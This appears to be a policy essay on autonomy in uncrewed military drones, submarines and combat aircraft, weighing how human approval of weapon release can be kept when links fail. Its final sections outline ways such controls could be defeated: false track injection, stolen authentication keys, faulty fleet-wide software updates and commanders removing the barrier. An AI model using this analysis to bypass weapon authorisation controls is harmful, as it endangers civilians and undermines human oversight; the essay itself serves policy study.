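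Russian engineers have also converted the V2U attack drone for unarmed use, the reverse of the Predator's conversion from reconnaissance to attack. Ukrainian experts describe a reconnaissance version with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing. Software recovered from the drones suggests that a courier version is in development. The camera and computer that help the attack version find targets could also help the reconnaissance version find things to photograph.

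### What else an army can do when the link fails

The V2U shows that an army may respond to jamming by giving up the link altogether. Armies do not have to let software choose targets, however, because there are several other ways to keep a machine useful when its link is jammed.

A fibre-optic cable carries video and commands that radio jamming cannot block. Bidochko lists it among the links that Ukrainian ground-robot units use. Hrytseniuk says that very few ground robots have one, because robots usually go out and come back, while a fibre-optic mission is typically one-way. CSIS adds that on a flying drone, the cable uses weight that could go to explosives or batteries. Cable is therefore more practical for a bomb that makes a single trip than for a supply robot that makes 18 trips a month.

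Relays are more flexible. Ukrainian units send signals through aerial drones and Starlink satellites as well as by direct radio, and switch between them depending on terrain and jamming. Militarnyi's *HIMERA Developed Digital Radio Communication for Termit 2.0 UGV* describes a new digital radio being developed for the TerMIT. Its maker is also developing mesh networks, in which each radio can pass on signals from others. Russia uses relays too. In August 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a different Russian drone with two mobile-network modems, which let an operator guide it to a target through phone masts (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia deploys new LTE-enabled drone to war zone* (2025)). So Russia was improving the link on one drone a few months before V2Us without any link appeared.

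But relays can fail. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that jams the frequencies Starlink terminals use. Even without jamming, Starlink often cannot carry enough data for continuous video from a combat robot. Relays also need equipment within range, which is harder to arrange at sea and especially under water, where radio hardly works.

A robot that can navigate alone can still drive home or finish its journey after losing every link. Bidochko names this ability among the current priorities for Ukrainian ground robots. It solves most of the lost-link problem for a supply robot, which can deliver its load without anyone watching. An armed robot can use the same software to withdraw or wait for the link to return, but, like the Marines' launcher, it still needs a link to receive a command to fire. A munition on a one-way flight can only complete an attack already ordered, land or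 crash without attacking, or look for a target itself.

Stopping is the simplest response but sometimes the worst, because a robot that halts in a crater or on an open road is an easy target. Losing a $13,000 machine and its cargo may be acceptable, but not if it is carrying a wounded soldier. A gun that stops firing could leave a position undefended, although its owners can reduce that risk by covering the same ground with other guns or soldiers.

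Link loss is therefore a strong reason for software that can navigate, and a fairly strong one for software that can finish an attack a person has ordered. Targeting autonomy becomes necessary only when an army also wants the weapon to attack something nobody had selected before the link failed. Armies are most tempted to want this from cheap munitions sent to search an area, because these cannot easily wait or return. They have much less reason to want it from the supply robots that make up most of Ukraine's fleet.

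A reliable radio link would not solve the shortage of operators. Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Turrets that detect and track targets automatically already let one Ukrainian operator cover three or four sectors. But if enemies appear in several sectors at once, even an operator with a reliable link has to leave some targets alone, approve shots with little time to look, or let the turrets fire without approval.

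## Uncrewed submarines and ships

Jamming sometimes cuts the radio links of ground robots in Ukraine. Submerged vehicles have almost no radio link even without jamming, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Navies are still buying large uncrewed submarines, with bays that can hold sensors, supplies or weapons. Uncrewed surface ships keep their radio link, so a person can still look at a target and approve each shot.

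### Why nobody can steer a submerged vehicle from afar

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. *Internet of Underwater Things and Big Marine Data Analytics* (2020), a survey of underwater networks, explains that only low frequencies, which carry little data, travel far. A signal at 1 megahertz, in the AM broadcasting band, loses nearly two thirds of its amplitude every 25 centimetres in typical seawater. At 10 kilohertz, the same loss occurs over about 2.5 metres.

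Navies use very low frequencies to send orders to submarines. According to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021), these signals reach a depth of about 20 metres and can carry slow text but not speech. Sending them requires enormous antennas on shore, so a submarine can receive these messages but cannot reply in the same way. An operator could in principle use them to order an uncrewed submarine to break off an attack, but would not know what it had found.

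*A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019) reports that light carries far more data than radio under water, but only over 50 to 100 metres. Longer distances require sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio through air.

Suppose an uncrewed submarine detects a ship and needs permission to attack from an operator 30 km away. Each message takes 20 seconds to cross that distance, plus the time needed to transmit it. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives data rates of tens to hundreds of bits per second for ranges of tens of kilometres. The table assumes 100 bits per second and typical sizes for four kinds of message.

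| What the submarine sends | Assumed size | Time until the operator has all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Text report: type of ship, position, course, speed | 320 bits | 23 seconds |
| One compressed sonar image | 80,000 bits | Nearly 14 minutes |
| Ten seconds of the ship's sound, at telephone quality | 640,000 bits | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| One minute of video | 60 million bits | About 7 days |

A short reply takes another 21 seconds. If the operator spends half a minute thinking about the text report, permission arrives about 75 seconds after the submarine began sending. By then a ship doing 20 knots has moved roughly 750 metres, which a homing torpedo could probably correct for. The ship moves about 9 km if the operator waits for the sonar image before replying.

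So the operator can approve an attack in reasonable time only by relying on the text report. The report might read "warship, 90 per cent", which gives the software's classification without the evidence behind it. The operator could check this against other information, such as a list of ships known to be in the area, but could not look at the target or listen to it. The operator would formally make the decision, but would depend almost entirely on the software's classification.

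At a higher rate of 500 bits per second, the image arrives in three minutes, and within a few kilometres an acoustic link can carry thousands of bits per second. But the example is optimistic in other ways. NATO's first standard for underwater acoustic links, issued in 2017, has a range of up to 10 km. *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (2022) lists water temperature, noise and echoes among the things that disrupt the signal, and lost messages have to be sent again. Anyone listening nearby may also hear the transmission, which is a serious drawback for a vehicle meant to hide.

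A cable avoids most of these problems. Companies that inspect the seabed commonly steer their vehicles by cable from a ship, and the operator sees live video. But the ship has to stay close, so a cable is little use for a mission thousands of kilometres from home.

### The Orca and the Ghost Shark

Boeing's Orca and Anduril's Ghost Shark are extra-large uncrewed submarines with room in the middle for a large payload. The US Navy wanted the Orca first of all to lay mines covertly. One planned load was the Hammerhead, a mine that sits near the seabed and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. The Orca therefore began as a weapons carrier, unlike the Predator or the army supply truck, although its bay can also carry other equipment.

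The Orca programme was $242 million over budget and three years late by the end of 2022, according to government auditors cited in TWZ's *Australia's Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Breaks Cover*. Boeing delivered the first Orca in December 2023 for extensive testing, according to Naval News' *First Look at the US Navy's Orca XLUUV with Massive Payload Module*, and five more were due to follow. In October 2026, the Croatian broadcaster N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne* still listed the Orca among the uncrewed submarines in development or production worldwide.

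Australia began developing the Ghost Shark with Anduril in 2022. Surveillance was its most clearly described purpose, but officials were already talking about weapons. The Drive's *This Is Australia's New 'Ghost Shark' Unmanned Combat Submarine* reports that Rear Admiral Peter Quinn warned that adversaries would have to assume every Ghost Shark could deploy lethal payloads. In September 2025 the government signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract, after spending about A$140 million on development. The Australian Department of Defence's announcement, *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025), lists the submarine's tasks as intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike.

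The government kept the weapons secret until 19 October 2026, when the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, presented three payloads at Anduril's Sydney factory. A Ghost Shark can carry up to 12 sea mines, a set of Altius aerial drones, or equipment for special forces, according to *Australia says unmanned submarine to carry mines, aerial drones* (The Straits Times). N1 reports that an Altius can scout or carry 4 kg of explosives to attack a ship. A video released that week shows a launcher with 12 tubes for the drones (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*).

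Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks and received the first in January 2026. It went to the navy for testing and acceptance, so its delivery did not mean it was ready to lay mines in a war. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, published by the anonymous newsletter Ghost Fleet Journal (2026), sensibly points out that revealing a payload does not establish how well it works in service. By October, Conroy claimed that the submarines were coming off the production line at an increasing rate.

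The Predator flew for years before anyone decided to arm it. Strike had been among the Ghost Shark's possible roles since the prototype, so there was no comparable decision to arm it late in its life. The change in October 2026 was mainly in how much the public knew.

### One bay for surveys or mines

In *Everything We Just Learned About The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine* (Trevithick, 2024), Shane Arnott, who led Anduril's maritime work, explains how the Ghost Shark is built. The nose and tail are separate pieces, and the payload goes into hull sections between them. Each section has its own power and data connections, and the owner can lengthen the submarine by adding sections. Anduril had requests for more than a dozen new military payloads. Commercial customers were also interested, mainly in surveying the seabed without a tether or a large surface ship.

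For a survey, technicians would fill the sections with sonars and recorders, and the submarine would drive back and forth in parallel lines over the area. To lay a minefield, they would install mines and a release mechanism, and the submarine would follow much the same kind of route, releasing mines at listed points. Neither Anduril nor the navy has published the details, but the navigation software would hardly need to change. A survey also helps people plan a minefield, because they need to know the depth and shape of the seabed.

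The payload for special forces resembles minelaying even more closely. Newdick (2026), in *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time*, describes its task as seabed resupply. The submarine carries a heavy container to a chosen spot and leaves it there. Minelaying also leaves a heavy object at a chosen spot, but the mine may later explode under a ship.

Outsiders have little chance of telling which payload is on board, and the Australian government wants this uncertainty. Conroy said in October 2025 that the submarine fits into a standard shipping container and that crews can launch it from any wharf. He argued that any container near the water in Australia could therefore have one inside, and called this "an important deterrence factor" (Australian Department of Defence, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025). In 2022, Quinn had similarly expected the submarine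 to create doubt among potential adversaries. A government that values this doubt has a reason to refuse inspections, even when the bay contains only sonars.

Naval News' *Candid Image Gives First Evidence Of China's Secretive Armed Underwater Drone* examines a photograph of a covered object on a truck in a Chinese city. It identifies the object from its outline as an extra-large underwater drone, "likely" armed with torpedoes, mines or missiles. The outline is decent evidence for the type of vehicle but much weaker evidence for what it carries. Photographs can also mislead about the vehicle itself. In 2024 Trevithick remarked that the Ghost Shark lacked the large extendable masts common on such submarines, but the October 2026 video shows it with two deployable masts.

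### Surface ships and their radio link

A surface ship can send video by satellite, so a person on another continent can follow what it does, as the Predator's crews did with their aircraft. The US Navy's Sea Hunter began as an unarmed vessel for tracking submarines. It later joined an experimental division with the Overlord ships, larger uncrewed vessels from a separate Pentagon programme (NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Announces Launch of Vanguard Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024)).

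The Overlord ships could steer themselves over long distances by 2021. One of them, Nomad, sailed 4,421 nautical miles (8,200 km), 98 per cent of it autonomously, according to Seapower's *SCO Plans for Overlord USV Transfer to Navy in January*. A small crew took the controls in the Panama Canal, as the canal's rules required. The Pentagon's figure does not indicate how busy the waters were or how often somebody ashore intervened.

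In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of another Overlord ship, Ranger, launching an SM-6, a missile that can hit aircraft and ships. Ranger had been a commercial boat that carried supplies to offshore platforms. According to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021), the launcher sat in a container on the back deck and tilted upwards to fire. TWZ's *Video Of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing An SM-6 Missile* adds that the launcher held four missiles.

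Arming Ranger was easier in one respect than arming the Predator, because a supply boat already has a strong, flat deck for heavy containers. The engineers still had to integrate the missile's electronics, but the boat's shape didn't change. Until the launcher rises, the ship looks from above like a workboat carrying a container.

The ship did not have to choose a target for the launch. A converted supply boat is unlikely to have a radar that can find distant aircraft or ships, so another ship or a command post would normally supply the target and order the shot. As with the driverless army launchers, the ship then carries the missiles, and people elsewhere decide when to use them.

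An uncrewed vessel controlled from elsewhere depends on its controllers surviving. In October 2026 a US uncrewed ship went to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. An article listed alongside Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* raises the question of what happens to uncrewed vessels if an enemy sinks the ship controlling them. Another ship could take over if it had the right equipment and a working link. Otherwise the vessel could sail home by itself, which would not require permission to fire anything.

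Ukraine has used uncrewed boats in combat far more than the United States has. Operators steer most of these boats by video towards a ship, where the boat explodes. Ukraine has also fitted some with missiles and used them to shoot down Russian aircraft, which SlashGear's *The Royal Australian Navy Has A Billion-Dollar Ghost Shark Submarine Fleet* describes as a technological first. The boats show that a continuous link to an armed vessel is practical in wartime, at least on the surface and while the satellite connection works.

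Much less is certain about Ukraine's underwater drones. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service claimed that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had badly damaged a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that the drones' software searches for targets, because a submarine in port stays in one place and people can choose it before launch.

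### Deciding before the vehicle dives

Crewed submarines have the same trouble communicating as uncrewed ones. Navies deal with it by giving the captain orders in advance and leaving the decision to fire to someone on board. An armed submarine without a crew has nobody on board to decide, so people have to decide earlier or from a distance, or keep weapons off the submarine.

To decide on an attack before the submarine left port, commanders would choose an area, a period and a type of target. If they chose one ship at its berth, a person would have selected the target. If they ordered the submarine to attack any warship of a certain class within a stretch of sea, its software would select the individual ships, and the submarine would be an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. The commanders' information would also become outdated. A strait that was closed to civilian traffic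 when the submarine left might be open again a week later.

Sea mines are a precedent for armed uncrewed submarines. The oldest kind explodes when a ship touches it. Later mines react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure, and navies can set some of them not to explode near small vessels. People decide where to put a mine and how to set it, perhaps months before it explodes, and nobody approves the individual target. During the Cold War, the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a moored capsule that detected submarines by sound and released a homing torpedo at them. A navy could reasonably argue that an uncrewed submarine with the same torpedo and similar software would differ from CAPTOR only in being able to move.

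The ability to move matters, though, because a moored mine threatens only the ships that come near it, and others can avoid it if they know where it is. The Hague Convention of 1907 on contact mines requires states to warn shipping about mined areas as soon as military needs allow. It also treats drifting mines more strictly than moored ones. A moored mine must become harmless if it breaks loose, while an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The rules cover only contact mines, not submarines that steer themselves, but they suggest that governments considered a weapon that moves without control worse than one that stays in place.

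On this view, the history of mines supports letting an uncrewed submarine attack inside a small, announced area for a limited time, but gives much less support to letting one attack while it searches an ocean for weeks. The long use of mines also doesn't show that they are harmless, because a mine can sink a merchant ship or fishing boat that the people who laid it never meant to attack. A mobile weapon could encounter more such vessels.

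### Surfacing for approval

An uncrewed submarine can also come close to the surface, raise a mast and connect to a satellite. The operator could then receive a photograph of the ship in seconds and examine it instead of relying on a text report. This makes the submarine easier to find, because a radar or a passing aircraft might detect the mast. Jamming could also block the connection, and then the submarine would have to hold its fire.

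Since 1943, submarine and aircraft crews have fired homing torpedoes, which steer towards the noise of a target. The crew chooses what to attack, and the torpedo finds it over the next few minutes. Many modern torpedoes also trail a wire that lets the crew correct the course or call off the attack. If an operator looks at a picture and approves one ship, an uncrewed submarine can fire the same kind of torpedo without its own software selecting the target.

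The US directive counts homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the weapon will find only the selected targets when its seeker switches on. This condition is easier to meet when the submarine fires at once. If it dives again and follows the ship for half an hour, the ship may have moved 18 km, and another vessel may be where the operator expected the target.

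The Ghost Shark's Altius aerial drones can use radio once they leave the water, so a person might see a drone's video and approve its attack even while the submarine is submerged. Far from Australia, this would require a relay or satellite link to the drone, about which the navy has published little. Without that link, a person could not see the video or approve the attack, as with the Russian munitions that fly without a modem.

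Approval near the surface works much less well for mines. An operator could use the satellite link to confirm that the submarine should still lay its mines at the planned position, which would guard against acting on outdated orders. But the operator would be approving the minefield, not an attack on any particular ship that later enters it.

### Keeping submerged vehicles unarmed

Navies could confine uncrewed submarines to surveying, listening and carrying supplies, and leave weapons to crewed submarines and to ships with a radio link. Losing contact with an uncrewed submarine would then matter little, as with supply robots on land, because it could finish its task or return by itself.

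The military objection is that such a ban would rule out some of the main uses for which the vehicles are bought. Minelaying was the Orca's first task. According to Anduril's Australian chief, David Goodrich, the Ghost Shark can lay mines at far lower cost and risk than a surface ship or a crewed vessel. The minefield might be no more dangerous to civilians than one laid by a crewed submarine, so a ban would put sailors at risk without removing the mines. This objection is strong against a ban on uncrewed minelayers, but weaker against a ban on uncrewed submarines that hunt ships with torpedoes, because a crew would otherwise have chosen the target.

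A government that accepted the limit would have to decide whether carrying mines counts as being armed. The US directive leaves this open because it excludes mines. If the rule covered only weapons that a submarine fires at a target, the Ghost Shark could still leave port with 12 mines and comply. If it covered all explosives, inspectors would need to open the payload sections before each voyage. They might manage that at a naval base, but a submarine that can launch from a container on any wharf doesn't have to leave from a naval base.

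## Uncrewed combat aircraft: separate software for flying and for using weapons

Navies could keep weapons off submarines that lose contact when they dive, but air forces want uncrewed fighters to carry missiles. Aircraft also have better radio links than submerged vehicles, so a person can in principle approve each shot while software flies the aircraft. The US Air Force has promised to work this way with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters such as the F-35. It also buys the CCA's mission software separately from the aircraft. If engineers can separate autonomous flying from the use of weapons in any single machine, they should be able to do it in a CCA.

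There are two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) so far. General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 by 2032. They will mainly fight other aircraft. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that officials also expect CCAs to jam enemy electronics and scout, so the same aircraft could carry missiles on one flight and only sensors on another.

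### Flight software and mission software

Flight software moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine so that the aircraft stays stable and holds the course that the mission software chooses. Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to patrol a stretch of coast. The mission software plans the route, points the sensors and commands a turn to the east at 9,000 metres. The flight software carries out the turn, and a sensible design lets it reject any turn that would break the wing or fly the aircraft into a mountain.

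The two programs communicate through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of standard interfaces that the government owns. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed it, along with a kit for writing mission software (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*). The Air Force calls its approach "mission autonomy sold separately". Colonel John Dayton explained that clear interfaces let the service develop the mission software independently of the aircraft (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force now publishes the standards openly so that more companies can write software to fit them.

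General Atomics and Anduril build the aircraft and presumably supply the flight software. They are responsible for making the flight software work with the mission software. When the Air Force validated the architecture in February 2026, the YFQ-42 was flying with mission software from RTX Collins and the YFQ-44 with mission software from Shield AI, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Anduril is also competing to supply mission software, so buying the two kinds of software separately does not guarantee that they come from different suppliers.

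The mission software is easy to replace. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a promotional web page for the architecture, the software can be moved between types of aircraft in hours. During one flight, a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's. Companies can update the mission software without changing the flight software, on which the aircraft's safety depends.

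But this division does not separate harmless from dangerous software. In another test that Open Arsenal describes, Shield AI's program flew a Northrop Grumman aircraft through a combat patrol and target engagement manoeuvres. The mission software positions an aircraft for an attack, but similar software would fly a reconnaissance patrol, so an air force that deleted it to make a CCA safe would also lose its use as an autonomous scout. Nearly all the firing equipment on the Army's driverless launcher is on a removable pallet, whereas a CCA needs a further boundary, between the mission software and the missile, to leave the decision to fire to a human.

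### From detection to release

A long-range shot at another aircraft begins when a sensor, on the CCA or elsewhere, detects an object. Software combines successive detections into a track, an estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. A person or a program then has to identify the object as hostile and select it as a target. The CCA flies to a position from which its missile can reach the target. A computer then gives the missile the target's position, checks that the missile is ready and launches it. The AIM-120, the American missile used in most of the recent tests, flies towards the target's predicted position, can receive corrections by radio on the way, and finds the target with its own radar at the end.

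The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". It announced the first missile launch by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a YFQ-44A, over the Mojave Desert. According to Mark Shushnar of Anduril, quoted by Breaking Defense, the company's Lattice software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft then launched its missile.

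On Shushnar's account, the order could have come before the aircraft moved into position, so software would have chosen the moment of launch. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) puts the order after the software had locked on and computed an intercept course. Both sequences fit the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target and the definition lets software time the shot. The later order is safer. If an airliner crosses the missile's path two minutes after an early order, the operator has to notice and cancel the attack, whereas an operator who has not yet given the order can withhold it.

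New Atlas attributes the need for a human order to a US combat protocol that forbids autonomous weapons release. Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban, so the rule, which the Air Force could change, is better understood as a promise about this programme.

The same Air Force release quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that CCAs can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". That phrase would cover an instruction such as "attack this aircraft when it comes within range", where a person has chosen the target, but also "attack any fighter that enters this area", where the software chooses and the CCA becomes an autonomous weapon. White presumably meant something like the first instruction, given the promise elsewhere in the release.

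### Who ordered the test shots

Drones fired at aircraft long before the CCA. The Air Force armed Predators with Stinger missiles in 2002, and one of them fired at an Iraqi fighter, which then shot the drone down. The recent tests involve faster aircraft, longer-range missiles and software that does more of the flying.

| Aircraft and date | Weapon | Target | Source of target data | Who gave the order |
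|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Gökdoğan radar-guided missile | Jet-powered drone, hit | Its own radar, according to its maker | Not stated |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | AIM-120 | Jet-powered drone, destroyed | An F/A-18F fighter | An operator aboard an E-7A |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Inert AIM-120 | Simulated aircraft | A track supplied to Lattice | An operator, reportedly on the ground |
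| Kizilelma, July 2026 | JET-230 supersonic missile | Target over the sea, hit | Not stated | Not stated |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | AIM-120 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The Australian test has the clearest chain of command. Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, reports that an operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 in flight. An F/A-18F found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but under the US definitions it was semi-autonomous, since a person approved an attack on one target.

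Preparing the MQ-28 for the shot took nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), or under eight, according to Boeing. Arming the Predator a quarter of a century earlier took about as long, although the MQ-28's missile is much larger and its target was moving fast.

Much less is known about Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone made by Baykar. Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025) reproduces Baykar's press release, according to which the drone's own Murad radar detected and tracked the target before the drone fired. The release does not confirm that a person ordered the shot. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) reports that five crewed F-16s took part. One or more of them could have supplied the target data, and people in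 the F-16s or on the ground could have controlled the drone. Turkey's air force commander watched from an F-16 cockpit, so human supervision seems likely, but this does not show that a person had to approve the launch.

The later Turkish tests are no clearer on this point. Kabakcı (2026), in *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile*, reports a shot from more than 120 km away and that Baykar's chairman led the test, but does not say who gave the command to fire.

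Breaking Defense called the YFQ-44A's missile "live", but an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. Both descriptions can be true if the rocket motor worked and the missile had no explosive warhead. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that it was tracking the target, which existed only as data.

The YFQ-42A fired its missile from an internal bay. The Kizilelma released guided bombs from its own bay in July 2026, according to *Baykar’s Kizilelma unmanned stealth drone scores direct hits* (Yıldırım, 2026). Internal bays make an aircraft harder to detect on radar, and they also hide whether it is armed. An observer could tell whether a Predator was armed by looking under its wings, but would have to see inside these newer aircraft.

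### What could stop the software from firing

In a crewed fighter, the pilot normally has to set a master arm switch and then press a trigger or button to release a weapon. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to do either, so engineers have to replace these controls with something that responds to a command from elsewhere. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the MQ-28's missile, told the Australian Department of Defence that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit.

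The simplest replacement is a rule in the mission software that prevents it from launching a weapon until it receives an operator's message. This works as long as the rule is correct and nobody changes it. But the same program initiates a launch and checks for permission, so an error in one part of it could disable the check.

Engineers can avoid that by partitioning the computer. The program that controls weapon release then runs in its own protected memory or on a separate processor, and the mission software can only send it requests. If the mission software crashes or requests a launch by mistake, the release program still checks for an operator's order. A-GRA already separates mission software from safety-critical flight software, and the release program could run on the safety-critical side. The Air Force does not seem to have announced whether it does.

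A separate arming circuit adds physical separation. MIL-STD-1760, the US military's standard for electrical connections between aircraft and weapons, provides a dedicated wire for "release consent". The weapon should act on safety-critical commands from the data connection only when that wire carries a signal. If an uncrewed aircraft's mission software can switch the wire on, the circuit protects against stray signals but not against the software. The circuit is an independent barrier only if the switch has its own receiver, or at least its own small computer that the mission software cannot control.

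Authentication addresses a different danger, that an order may come from the wrong source. The operator's console uses a secret key to add a code to each order, and the aircraft checks the code before acting on the order. A good order also specifies the aircraft, the target and an expiry time. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to fire and replay it an hour later, or faulty software could use permission for one target to attack another. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons for a similar purpose since the 1960s.

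The July release does not mention any of these mechanisms. It describes tests of the data link between aircraft and weapon, and simulations in which the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. Those tests show that the aircraft fires when a person orders it to. To show that it will not fire otherwise, testers would have to make the mission software send a launch command without a person's order and confirm that the missile stayed on the aircraft. The Air Force may have run such a test without publishing the results.

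### Drones that could do more than their operators allow

Some weapons already in use depend heavily on their owners choosing to limit their autonomy. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator to approve each target. Just Security reports that they can coordinate group attacks through Lattice, and that Anduril has marketed them with an operator only "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A customer could apparently change the drone from semi-autonomous to supervised autonomous by changing how operators use it. Just Security attributes the wait for approval partly to the drone's design, so the Altius may have a technical lock, but the article does not identify one.

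The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, has less unused autonomy than the Altius. Early versions of this munition could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, but operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only in the final dive. If the operators had relied fully on the guidance software, a person would still have chosen the target. An Altius operating without its operator's approval would choose its own target, so requiring that approval matters much more.

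A manufacturer's description of a weapon cannot establish how an army will use it, because owners do not always follow that description. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator carries out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. The incident illustrates the problem, though it is weak evidence about the drone's software.

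Just Security also traces many of these restraints to weaknesses in the technology, such as vulnerability to hacking and the risk of attacking the wrong target. To the extent that these weaknesses are the reason, operators will have less cause to hold back as the software improves, whereas a barrier built into the aircraft would not weaken in the same way.

### The case for an independent barrier

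Suppose a CCA's weapon release circuit is controlled by its own small computer, which keeps it locked until it receives an authenticated order for a specific target. The mission software can search, track, manoeuvre and recommend a shot, but it cannot launch a weapon. If the software misidentifies an airliner as a bomber, the missile stays on the aircraft unless a person makes the same mistake and orders the launch.

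Such a barrier could also be simpler to test than the software it restrains. A release computer only has to check a few conditions, so engineers can examine nearly every way it might behave, which they cannot do for mission software that responds to weather, other aircraft and an enemy. Because several companies supply mission software, the Air Force could certify one release computer and keep it in place whichever program was flying the aircraft. The aircraft would keep all its other autonomy, so a CCA that lost its radio link could continue scouting or fly home.

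Long-range air combat often leaves time for a human to order a shot. The Gökdoğan has a reported range of about 40 miles (65 km). Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, would cover that distance in about 108 seconds, long enough for a pilot to consider one target. A pilot supervising four CCAs, each tracking three aircraft, would have nine seconds per target if all of them approached together. The barrier would still require an order for each shot, but the pilot might have little time to do more than agree with the software. Patriot air-defence crews in 2003 also faced the question of whether such agreement is real control.

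### How the barrier could fail

The Air Force wants to change mission software often. Open Arsenal lists the ability to send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at the same time as a benefit of A-GRA. If the rule requiring a human order is a setting in that software, one faulty update could remove it from hundreds of aircraft at once. A separate release computer would still enforce the rule, as long as the same update could not reprogram it.

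Even then, an update could change what the operator approves. Suppose the old software labelled an aircraft "hostile" at 95 per cent confidence, and the new version does so at 80 per cent. Less certain targets will appear on the operator's screen with the same label, and the operator will probably approve more of them. The release computer would still receive only valid orders. The update would probably not trigger a senior review under Directive 3000.09 either, because a CCA is exempt if a person always chooses its targets.

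False sensor data is a harder problem, because a barrier checks who gave the order, not whether the target is real. The YFQ-44A showed this harmlessly in a test when it launched a real missile at an aircraft that existed only as data. An enemy who could insert a false track might get the same result in combat. Sharing data can make the deception worse. In the Australian test, the F/A-18F supplied the track to all three aircraft, so an operator who relied only on that track would have repeated any error in it. The E-7A has its own powerful radar, and an operator who checks the target with it is much better protected than one who only views the shared track on another screen.

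An enemy might also capture the link and send orders directly. An arming circuit without authentication would accept any correctly formatted signal. Authentication stops an outsider who can transmit but lacks the key, though it cannot detect a stolen key or a compromised console. Malicious software on the console could show the operator one target and send an order for another.

Passing control between aircraft increases this risk. An operator aboard the E-7A took control of the MQ-28 only after take-off, and the US Air Force is working out how fighter pilots will control CCAs from their cockpits. Each control station needs a key to prove its authority, so adding stations gives an enemy more keys to steal. The Air Force could limit the damage from a stolen key by issuing keys that expire after each mission. Jamming is less dangerous in this respect because the barrier stays locked when it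 receives no signal.

But commanders also have a reason to remove a locked barrier between flight and weapons software. A collaborative combat aircraft that loses its link near enemy fighters can flee but cannot shoot, and the enemy may shoot it down. After losing enough aircraft this way, an air force might decide to let the software fire at anything matching a hostile profile whenever the link is down. In the United States, senior officials would have to review the resulting autonomous weapon, but they belong to the same department that is trying to win the battle.

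How much the barrier would slow commanders depends on how engineers built it. Commanders could order a change to a software setting across the fleet overnight. Replacing a release circuit on 500 aircraft would require parts, technicians and test flights. That work would give people inside the air force time to object, and it would leave records that could help investigators find out who gave the order. Although the aircraft's owner can eventually defeat a hardware barrier, the delay and the records are advantages over the restraint on the Altius.

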